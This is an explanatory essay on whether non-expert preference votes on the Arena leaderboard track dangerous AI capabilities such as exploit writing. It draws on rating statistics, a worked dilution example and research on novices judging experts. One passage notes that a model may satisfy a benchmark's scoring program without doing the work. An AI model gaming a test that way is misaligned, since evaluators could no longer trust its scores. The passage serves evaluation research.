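# Can non-expert preference judgments reveal the AI capabilities that matter for risk?

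## How preference votes become a rating, and which capabilities matter for risk

Arena is a public website where people compare answers from AI chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, and then Arena in January 2026. Most of the systems it compares are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to reply to whatever a user types. Arena combines the votes into one number for each model, called its rating, and publishes a ranked list. Developers quote their places on that list, and some pay for more detail. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 the evaluations Arena sells to AI companies and other businesses were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

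Governments and AI developers worry about a narrower set of skills than people usually need from a chatbot: breaking into computer systems, doing the work of an AI researcher, and helping someone make a biological weapon. Few people who vote on Arena could judge answers to questions in these areas. The ratings might still carry information about such skills, for instance if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest. How much information they carry depends first on what a single vote records and how votes are turned into a rating.

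### From a prompt to a vote

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains the voting process to new users. A visitor types a prompt of their choice, and the site sends it to two models it has picked and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation if neither model is clearly better, then votes for one of them, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it picks a new pair for the next prompt. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ* those votes do not count towards the ranking.

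A preference vote is one person's choice of the better of two AI responses to the same prompt, usually made without knowing which models wrote them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on the platform, explains why it asks only for a comparison. It is hard to get a large and changing crowd of voters to apply the same marking scheme, but anyone can pick the better of two answers. Voters decide for themselves what "better" means. Arena's *How It Works* tells them to choose the answer that "best fits your needs", and they can vote without checking a fact or running any code.

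At a machine-learning conference in 2024, Chiang and colleagues showed a slide with an example vote. The imagined user notices a wrong interpretation in answer A, finds answer B correct and well organised, and clicks B. On the same slide, they called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Satisfaction matches correctness in this example because the user can tell that A is wrong, but the case that matters for risk is the one where the user can't tell that an answer is wrong.

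### Who votes

The number of votes has grown quickly. By January 2024 the founders had collected about 240,000 from some 90,000 users. In August 2024 Arena's operators released a public log of 1.8 million comparisons. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the total had passed 3 million by the site's second anniversary in spring 2025. On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models.

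The right total for text is the roughly nine million votes behind the leaderboard, although larger totals have been published. In mid-2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users, while Constantin, writing at about the same time, reported more than 10 million side-by-side comparisons. The 82 million presumably includes image and video votes, as well as votes that never reach a ranking.

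Much less is known about the voters. Arena describes them as a mixture of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and Chiang and colleagues expected hobbyists and researchers to dominate. Neither description comes from a survey. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the 2023–24 log in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, but they could follow a voter over time only through a scrambled identifier derived from a network address, which does not show whether the voter writes software for a living.

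The prompts can be studied. In mid-2025, about 26% of them involved coding and 7% mathematics, and slightly more than half were in English, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The platform also sorts prompts into 23 occupational fields and runs a separate Expert ranking, which uses prompts "estimated to be asked by people at the forefront of their field", according to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*. This estimate concerns the prompt and doesn't establish that the voter is an expert. For example, a student who pastes in a graduate exam problem has submitted a prompt that could qualify as expert, but may not know which of the two answers is right.

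Chiang and colleagues made one direct check on the quality of votes. They took 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, and one of two weaker models, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge them again without seeing the models' names. The students looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. The original voters agreed with them in 73% to 83% of cases, while the students agreed with one another in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The result is respectable for everyday questions, but the test was easy because the models were far apart in quality and the "experts" were careful readers with a search engine, who may have had no training in the subject of the prompt.

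Here, a non-expert is a judge who could not do the task or check the answer without help. Whether someone is a non-expert therefore depends on the prompt. A hospital pharmacist is an expert on drug interactions but a non-expert on memory corruption in a web browser. Some of Arena's voters could certainly judge an exploit (a program or input that uses a software flaw to gain access), but Arena does not distinguish their votes from anyone else's.

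### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments in which people compare things two at a time. It gives each competitor a single number and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two such numbers. On the scale familiar from chess, the formula is

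P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings of the two models. If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero, 10^0 is 1, and each model has an even chance. Suppose now that A leads by 39 points. Then R_B − R_A is −39, and dividing by 400 gives −0.0975. Ten raised to that power is about 0.799, and 1/1.799 is about 0.556. Leaving ties aside, A should win about 55.6% of the votes between them, and B the other 44.4%.

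A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of votes, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to about 91%, or odds of ten to one. On 22 November 2026, the top fifteen models on the text leaderboard were within 34 points of each other, so the formula gives the leader just under 55% of votes against the fifteenth.

The 400 and the 10 are conventions. Chiang and colleagues write the same relation with e in place of 10 and no 400, and multiplying their coefficients by about 174 gives points on the chess scale. Arena's software finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. The site shows closely matched pairs more often because their order is least certain, so the calculation weights each vote to offset the uneven sampling. Arena can also apply style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting.

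Giving each model a single number loses information about how models compare. If A leads B by 39 points and B leads C by 39, the formula puts A ahead of C by 78 and predicts that A will beat C 61% of the time, even if no voter has ever compared A and C. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The overall rating also doesn't distinguish between kinds of prompt, although results can differ greatly between them. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2 on thirty prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming small games in Python and 53% of the time on film recommendations. An overall rating combines such results in proportion to how often people send each kind of prompt.

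Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, because the 1,000 cancels in the subtraction. To fix the scale, LMArena's 2025 analysis set one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and rated the others relative to it, though any other number would have worked. The scale has no natural zero, and no rating marks the point where a model gains a particular ability. A model rated 1,500 tends to win against one rated 1,400, but judging whether either can break into a hospital's network requires other evidence that links ratings to that ability.

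One of the four buttons, "both are bad", records something closer to an absolute verdict. Chen and colleagues used it to see whether voters' standards change. They kept only models whose versions never changed, which left 1.26 million votes, and compared verdicts on the same pairs of models over fifteen months. The share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Individual voters chose it more often over time, and later arrivals chose it more often than earlier ones. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. Voters had raised their standard of what was acceptable but still ranked the models much as before.

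The result supports using the relative comparisons, at least as a stable record of taste, but it rules out using satisfaction to measure AI progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023, a lead of roughly 220 rating points. Yet voters called both answers bad in 19.4% of all comparisons on the site at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

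### Capabilities that matter for risk

A risk-relevant capability is a skill that could contribute to severe harm, such as offensive cyber work, research engineering or helping to make biological weapons. Computers can often check whether cyber and research engineering tasks succeeded, which makes it practical to compare votes on them with a more reliable measure. Both skills are still hard for voters to verify, because people without expertise, tools or time can't judge success by reading the output.

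The simplest test of cyber skills is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from competitions for human hackers. The organisers plant a weakness in a program or website and hide a secret string of characters, the flag, behind it. The model gets a command line and some tools, and it solves the task only if it submits the right string. These tasks measure separate skills, such as breaking a badly designed cipher or working out what a program does without its source code, and the model starts with the information that a solution exists.

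Exploit development is closer to real attacks. The target is often real software with a real flaw, and the model must write an input that triggers the flaw or, at a harder level, one that lets an attacker run their own commands. Testers run the exploit to see whether it works. To check the result, they often run it again on a repaired version of the software, where it should fail. Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can string many steps together. The model may have to get into one machine, find a password there, use it to reach a second machine, and continue to a target deep inside the network, with credit for each stage. Many ranges have no defenders on watch, so success on them does not prove that a model could get through a well-guarded network.

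The best-known early test of research engineering is RE-Bench, published in 2024 by Wijk and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, each with a working but mediocre starting solution, access to graphics processors and a scoring program. One problem is to make a small piece of graphics-processor code run as fast as possible, and the score depends on the measured running time. Another is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, but higher scores are possible. As a human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

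With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents of late 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those models are long out of date, but the results still illustrate the general difficulty that a model's score depends on the test conditions as well as on the model.

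Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. It includes choosing the model's tools, prompts and computing budget and, for dangerous skills, removing safeguards that would make it refuse. If a model fails after weak elicitation, a determined user might still succeed with it.

### A working exploit and a winning answer

RE-Bench and the cyber tests are task benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by a test, a known answer or an outcome rather than by preference. A model earns a point for an exploit if, for example, the target program crashes or the attacker's command runs. The quality of its explanation doesn't affect the score. Suppose that two models answer the same request on Arena, and one produces a working exploit with terse comments while the other produces a broken exploit with a clear explanation of how it should work. A voter who can't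 run either exploit can judge them only by what the models wrote about them.

Arena also tests models under ordinary conditions. Conversations in the founders' data from January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, whereas a single human attempt on RE-Bench lasts eight hours. The models had their usual safeguards, and the operators ran prompts through a moderation filter, which flagged 3% of them as unsafe. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their work measured helpfulness and did not address safety. In November 2026 the heading on Arena's text leaderboard was "Which model is the best at everyday chat?"

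Task benchmarks have weaknesses of their own. A model may have seen the tasks in its training data, or may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, and a benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once most of them solve every task. Benchmarks are also expensive. The human attempts on RE-Bench took more than 500 hours of experts' time, and the AI runs cost extra. Developers and government institutes keep some of their hardest tests private, partly to keep the answers out of training data and partly because the details could help an attacker, and they do not always publish the scores. Volunteers cast preference votes in exchange for free use of the models, and the resulting ratings are public and cover nearly every model that a developer has released. If ratings tracked the dangerous skills closely enough, anyone could follow those skills across hundreds of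 models at almost no cost.

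## The argument from votes to dangerous capabilities

Researchers use ratings to forecast models' scores on hacking tests, and others use them to compare the best American models with the best Chinese ones. Both uses assume that votes reveal something about skills that most voters cannot check. "Reveal" can mean at least three things here, and some are much easier to support than others.

### Trend, order and threshold

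Votes might reveal a trend, since ratings have risen over the years as models have become more capable. They might reveal an order, where the higher-rated of two models from the same generation is also better at a given skill, such as writing exploits. Or they might reveal a threshold, a rating at which models become able to do something dangerous.

The trend in capabilities is the easiest part of the argument to show. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many task benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. By 22 November 2026, the original GPT-4 ranked 307th of the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard. Newer models have overtaken it on both measures, so someone who saw only the Arena ratings would have got the direction of progress right.

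However, any two measures that rise over time will be correlated. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they are older, but within a single class, shoe size doesn't help identify the best reader. Similarly, ratings could rise along with hacking skill over three years and still be a poor guide to which of this month's models is the best hacker.

Votes can put some models in the wrong order even when the overall agreement is good. The French government runs a voting site called Compar:IA, which works much like Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, compared the site's ranking of 38 models with Epoch's index and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Yet on 27 July 2026 the live site ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (index score 140) 5th and the newer, more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro (155) 15th.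 With style control, they ranked 12th and 27th, still in the wrong order.

Ratings are only relative, so they cannot show on their own whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether all of the models or none of them could take over a company's network. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Unlike a rating, a four-hour horizon means something without reference to any other model. Evaluators could note the ratings past models had when they first passed a hacking test, but then the test would supply the threshold, and the link between test and rating would have to hold for new models too.

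### Four premises

The argument from votes to dangerous capabilities needs roughly these premises:

1. Voters can tell better answers from worse ones, even beyond their own competence.
2. Pooling many votes removes the voters' errors.
3. What voters perceive goes together with the skills they cannot perceive.
4. The prompts and models put to the vote cover the skills in question.

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues asserted versions of premises 1 and 4. They wrote that the crowd's votes agreed well with experts' votes and that users' prompts were diverse and hard enough to distinguish between models. Conclusions about exploits require stronger versions of these premises than conclusions about everyday helpfulness do.

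Premise 1 would fail if voters did no better than chance at picking the correct answer to questions they could not answer themselves. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Who Defines "Best"?*, using 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. They selected mathematical questions with a definite answer, had two AI models grade the responses, and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the graders agreed. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. That is well above chance, but presumably many of these voters could have checked the sum or already knew the answer. Voters' mistakes tended to involve complex formulas or precise calculations, such as taxes and discount rates. Other votes in the same data cannot have been about correctness. Voters still named a winner 56% of the time when both mathematical answers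 were right, and 79% of the time when the prompt was merely a greeting.

Premise 2 holds when mistaken voters are as likely to favour A as B, because their errors cancel out as the number of votes grows. It would fail if a feature unrelated to correctness swayed most voters the same way, since more votes would then only make the wrong result look more certain. Bold text may be such a feature. In 127,092 French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, or about 18 points on the rating scale, after they allowed for length, vocabulary and the models' identities. This association may not all reflect error, since models that voters like also tend to use more formatting, and a well-organised answer may really be better. The researchers say that only an experiment that varied the presentation and kept the content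 fixed could separate these explanations.

Premise 3 matters most if voters cannot judge exploits directly. They can see whether a model writes clearly and follows instructions, so the argument depends on these qualities correlating with skill at exploits. The premise would be much less plausible if models with nearly equal ratings had very different exploit scores, or if the correlation between ratings and exploit scores disappeared among models of the same generation.

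Premise 4 fails if people hardly ever ask for the skill, or if the version of a model that matters never appears on the site. A developer may have a stronger unreleased model, or may run the public one with tools and without safeguards. As for what people ask, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, searched 1.7 million prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found 14,727 about digital security or privacy, or 0.87%. They read 450 of these, fifty from each of nine topics. Only 6.9% asked for help with something harmful or offensive, and that group included a request to open a private browsing window on a computer where an employer had disabled it. The researchers left out conversations flagged as toxic, so the true share of harmful requests is probably higher, and WildChat and Arena have different users. Still, requests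 for working exploits must be a very small part of ordinary use.

Some evidence suggests that votes track a skill less closely when few prompts test it. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared Arena ratings with groups of benchmarks and found a weaker link for skills such as understanding long documents. The paper attributes this to a shortage of suitable prompts, not to voters' inability to judge the answers. If the same were true of exploits, votes would contain more information about that skill if more people asked for them.

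Premises 3 and 4 can partly stand in for each other. If exploit skill always rose with everyday usefulness, it would hardly matter how few people asked for exploits. Votes would also record the skill directly, without relying on a correlation, if large numbers of competent voters tested models on exploits. No version of the four premises establishes a threshold, but a loose version of premise 3 is enough to support a trend. To support an order, premise 3 must hold within a generation.

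### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described a way of checking such measures for convergent validity, which is agreement with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity, which is weak agreement with measures of other things. A new anxiety questionnaire should agree closely with established ones and less closely with a vocabulary test. If it agrees equally well with both, it may be measuring how carefully people read the questions.

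The correlation of 0.72 with Epoch's index is evidence that votes measure general ability. Agreement was uneven for narrower skills. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 0.41 and 0.38 with the programming benchmarks SciCode and Aider Polyglot. The SciCode comparison included only twelve models and the Aider Polyglot comparison only ten, so both figures are very uncertain. Adjusting the French ranking for formatting did not improve its agreement with any of the seven benchmarks they tested. *From Benchmarks to Skills* reports only a weak link between GPQA and Arena ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the French correlation of 0.75.

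Discriminant validity is harder to establish for AI models because their abilities tend to rise together. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks often agreed with rankings from knowledge benchmarks as closely as with each other. A single ability score predicted which individual questions a model would get right nearly as well as separate scores for reasoning and knowledge.

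This supports premise 3, since a measure of one ability is then a fair measure of the others. It also makes it hard to show that votes carry information about hacking in particular. Ratings would correlate with exploit scores even if voters perceived only general ability, and a model's release date would probably correlate with those scores too. Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model completes in a single exchange, so their results may not extend to long tasks with tools, which cause most of the worry about hacking.

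Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree, and that a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used an AI judge largely formed a separate group. Voting is also a scoring method, so if voters rank models similarly on programming and on science, part of the similarity may come from what people like in answers generally.

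Some critics think the result mostly reflects what voters like. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical questions. They rely on earlier research that found some developers privately tested many variants of a model on Arena and published only the best result. That is good evidence that those developers tuned models to the leaderboard, but it does not show that the tuning improved persuasiveness. Researchers could test whether ratings track persuasiveness or exploit skill more closely by comparing them with separate measures of each, using models of about the same age.

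### A worked example of dilution

Suppose model A is better than model B at writing exploits and equal at everything else. Two percent of prompts are about exploits. On those prompts, 10% of voters can tell which answer is better, and they choose A 90% of the time. Every other vote is a coin flip.

Voters who can tell the difference cast 0.2% of all votes (2% × 10%). A gets 90% of these, or 0.18% of all votes, plus half of the remaining 99.8%, or 49.9%. A therefore wins 50.08% of the votes, a lead of about 0.6 rating points under the Bradley–Terry formula.

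Detecting that lead takes about 1.5 million votes between A and B. Because the two models are nearly equal, the 95% margin of error on A's share of n votes is about 0.98/√n, and it has to shrink to 0.0008, A's surplus over one half. Even with 1.5 million votes, the lead would go undetected about half the time. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed between 6,312 and 54,137 votes for each of the leading text models, against all opponents combined. If all 54,137 had been against a single rival, the margin of error would still have been about 0.004, or 3 points on Arena's rating scale. Arena treats two models as tied when their ranges of plausible ranks overlap, so A and B would almost certainly appear as a tie.

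A small difference in style would outweigh the difference in exploits. If voters liked B's manner just enough to give it 51% of the votes, that would be worth 7 points, about twelve times A's advantage, and B would rank higher.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table below, voters who can tell still choose A 90% of the time.

| Share of votes on exploit prompts | Voters who can tell | A's share of the votes | A's lead in points | Votes needed |
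|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87% | 10% | 50.03% | 0.2 | 7.9 million |
| 2% | 10% | 50.08% | 0.6 | 1.5 million |
| 2% | 50% | 50.4% | 2.8 | 60,000 |
| 2% | 100% | 50.8% | 5.6 | 15,000 |
| 100% | 10% | 54% | 28 | 600 |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | 147 | 24 |

The top row uses the proportion of security and privacy prompts that Kim and colleagues found, which is generous because few of those prompts concerned exploits. The rows with 100% are for a separate ranking that counts only exploit prompts. If 2% of all prompts qualified, Arena would need about 30,000 votes between A and B to collect the 600 required for this ranking, instead of 1.5 million, because it would discard votes on other prompts, where either model is equally likely to win. For similar reasons, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* recommends using the site's Expert ranking, which keeps only the hardest prompts, to tell leading models apart.

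Jung and colleagues found an apparent case of dilution. None of the eight Claude models in their data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. According to an explanation they generated with an AI model, these wins came from correctness and precision with structured data, which few prompts on the site required.

Separating out the exploit prompts works only if the voters who cannot tell whether an exploit works are guessing at random. Suppose instead that they lean slightly towards B because its broken exploit comes with a clearer explanation. If they choose B 54.4% of the time, they cancel out the informed 10%. At 55%, B comes out ahead on exploits, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong result look more certain.

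A's skill would be much easier to see if A also had an advantage on everyday prompts. If A won 55% of ordinary votes, it would lead by about 35 points, and fewer than 400 votes would be enough to detect that lead. The ranking would then correctly put A, the better exploit writer, first, even though hardly any of its lead would come from votes on exploits.

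## When people can recognise expertise they do not have

In the dilution example, most voters could not tell a working exploit from a broken one, so they guessed or leaned towards the clearer explanation. People are in a similar position when they choose a surgeon or a mechanic. Plato raised the problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Philosophers have since worked out what evidence a non-expert could use. Psychologists, economists and health researchers have measured how well people judge lecturers, doctors and mathematics they have never studied. People did much better in some studies than in others.

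### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and must decide which to believe. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none firm enough to settle the dispute. Goldman counts people as experts only if they hold many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions, so a reputation for expertise is not enough.

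Much of what an expert says is "esoteric", meaning that the novice cannot check whether it is true. The novice also finds it hard to judge whether the expert's evidence supports the conclusion. Goldman looks at five kinds of evidence that novices might use instead: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts by third parties (including degrees and licences), signs of bias, and track records. Arena's voters see two anonymous texts, so they lack most of this evidence.

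Arguments can help even a novice who cannot follow them. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages a reply, Goldman thinks this is some indication, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. He puts less trust in quick, smooth delivery, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. On Arena, the models do not respond to each other's answers, so voters have no exchange to watch and are left mainly with how well each answer reads. A voter could paste one model's objection into the next message and see how both models deal with it, but conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the founders' data, so few people can have done this.

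Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Suppose expert X would accept a certain claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. X's acceptance is then four times as likely if the claim is true, and a novice who started at even odds should become 80% confident. If expert Y also accepts the claim, the novice should multiply that four by a second ratio:

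P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is true) / P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and works independently, this ratio is also four. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16, which raises the novice's confidence to 94%. If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the novice should stay at 80%. The novice should also stay at 80% if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A voter who asks a third chatbot to settle a disagreement may not get an independent opinion, because chatbots learn from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes.

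A novice can use credentials and signs of bias only if they know who is speaking. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knew a study's sponsor could allow for this difference. Arena has a good reason to hide the models' names, since a famous name might win votes, but hiding them also stops voters from using anything they might know about the source.

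Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can tell whether a system works after a repair. If a person is repeatedly right on questions with many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation.

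An Arena rating records how earlier voters judged a model's answers. It would be a track record in Goldman's sense only if those voters had found out whether the answers were right. A score on a task benchmark is closer to a track record. Someone who has never written an exploit can still understand that one model captured 30 flags out of 40 and another captured 12.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways novices can decide whom to believe. They can assess the issue themselves or assess the reliability of the people giving the answers. Goldman and most later philosophers chose the second approach, because experts' training gives them a large advantage on the issue. In an anonymous vote, people can use only the first approach, even on subjects they know nothing about.

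### Talking like an expert

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss that work fluently with practitioners without being able to do it. People usually gain interactional expertise by spending years around practitioners.

Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, and in 2006 he tested whether he could pass for one. He and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven could not tell which answers came from the physicist, and two picked Collins. Even these experts could not identify who could do the physics from written answers alone.

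The same problem affects votes on exploits. A language model can learn from thousands of published reports to describe a flaw convincingly, in the way security researchers do, without being able to exploit it. An expert would catch many of the mistakes but would still want to run the code to check that the exploit works.

Interactional expertise can also make someone a better judge. The manager of a security team may be unable to write an exploit but still know which claims to doubt and what to ask next. This manager and a voter who has never seen code may both count as non-experts on a given prompt, but the manager's vote would probably be more informative.

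### Qualities that buyers can and cannot see

Economists have studied the same difficulty in markets. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the colour of a shirt, which a buyer can inspect before buying, from experience qualities, such as the taste of tinned fish, which show only in use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers cannot easily judge even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair may never learn whether the repair was necessary. They were interested in fraud, because a mechanic who both diagnoses and fixes the fault can profit from the driver's ignorance.

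AI outputs can be sorted in the same way, although the category depends on who is judging.

| Output | What would show its quality | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | Opening it and clicking on things | Search, for almost anyone |
| A script that renames a folder of photographs | Running it once | Experience, for almost anyone |
| An exploit | Running it on the flawed program and on a repaired copy | Experience for a security tester, credence for most voters |
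| A plan for a research project | Months of experiments, and even then a good plan may fail through bad luck | Credence for most voters, and partly for experts |

A voter may be able to judge some qualities of an output but not others. For example, they can see that a login page looks right and that its button works, but not that the page stores passwords unencrypted.

The timing of the vote also matters. Arena accepts votes from people who have only read a script as well as from people who have run it. Those who vote without running the script must take its experience qualities on trust, as if they were credence qualities.

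### Weak performers as judges

Judging a skill may require much the same knowledge as having it. To test this idea, Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question English grammar test. Four to six weeks later, they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter and asked them to estimate how many questions each of five other students had answered correctly.

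For each grader, the researchers correlated the five estimates with the five true scores. The average correlation was 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. The weak students' estimates were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with 1.8 for the strong students. The weak students had scored at the 10th percentile on average but guessed they were at the 61st, and they did not lower their guesses after seeing better work in the tests they graded.

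A common criticism of Kruger and Dunning applies only to these self-ratings. As Scientific American explains, students in the bottom quarter average about the 12.5th percentile by definition, so even a guess near the middle looks like a huge overestimate. The criticism does not affect the grading task, in which the researchers compared each estimate with another student's actual score.

The weak graders could still partly distinguish good tests from bad ones, with a correlation of 0.37. A large group of them might produce a reasonable ranking if they made different mistakes.

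Training closed the gap in another of Kruger and Dunning's experiments. They gave 140 students ten logic problems, each of which involved choosing which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 problems. Half of the students then read a short training packet, and everyone marked their own answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had read the packet marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The result is encouraging, but all ten problems depended on the same kind of reasoning, which a short packet could explain. A voter would need to learn much more to assess an exploit for a web browser.

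In a later review, *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) concluded that most people also fail to recognise genius and superior ideas in others. He warned that pooling opinions can mislead when too few people recognise the best idea. If this applies to chatbots, votes could separate poor models from decent ones but miss differences among the best models, which are the most likely to have dangerous skills.

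### Lecturers, students and later learning

The Dr Fox lecture is the best-known demonstration that style can win over an educated audience. Armstrong (1980) describes the experiment, which Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published in 1973. They gave an actor an impressive but fictitious biography and had him lecture on game theory in medical education, about which he knew nothing. The lecture consisted of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. In three sessions, each with half an hour for discussion, 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators heard it. They rated it clear and stimulating, and according to Armstrong none of them realised it was nonsense.

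The researchers had no sensible lecture for comparison and did not measure learning. Ware and Williams (1974) included both in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*. They filmed the same actor giving six versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory. The versions covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, each in a lively and a flat style. Each of 207 students watched one version, rated it and took a 26-question test.

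| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students noticed missing content and rated the fullest lecture far above the others. When the delivery was lively, the differences in ratings were small enough to be due to chance, even though test scores fell from 12.5 to 9.5 as the lectures covered less.

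Across all six versions, average ratings and average test scores have a correlation of 0.87, mainly because lively delivery raised both. The students' ratings would be little help in choosing among the three lively lectures, so the correlation alone makes students look like better judges of how much a lecture teaches than they are. Leading chatbots all write fluently, so voting between two of them may be more like choosing between two lively lectures than between a lively one and a flat one.

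Students' motivation also affected their ratings. Marsh and Ware (1981), in *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales*, reanalysed two such experiments and separated the ratings into five aspects. When students had an incentive to learn, as in a real course, the amount of content affected their ratings of the lecturer's knowledge, and delivery affected only their ratings of enthusiasm. Without an incentive, delivery had more effect than content on all five aspects. Arena's ratings do not distinguish between voters who need a correct answer for their work and voters who are trying out the site for fun.

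The wording of the question can matter as much as the motivation. For *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original film to several groups of students. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* that the students still liked the lecture when the researchers left out the flattering introduction and warned them against agreeing with everything on the questionnaire. Even a class that had studied game theory liked it. But when Peer and Babad asked whether they had learned anything, which the original questionnaire had not asked, almost all of them said no. Similarly, people who vote for the better of two answers may doubt that either is true, but their votes don't record that doubt.

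The economists Scott Carrell and James West compared student evaluations with learning at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. In 2010 they reported that instructors whose students did well on that exam tended to get better evaluations, but that these students tended to do worse in later courses that built on the first. The students had recognised teaching that prepared them well for the exam, but they could not yet see how well it had prepared them for the next course.

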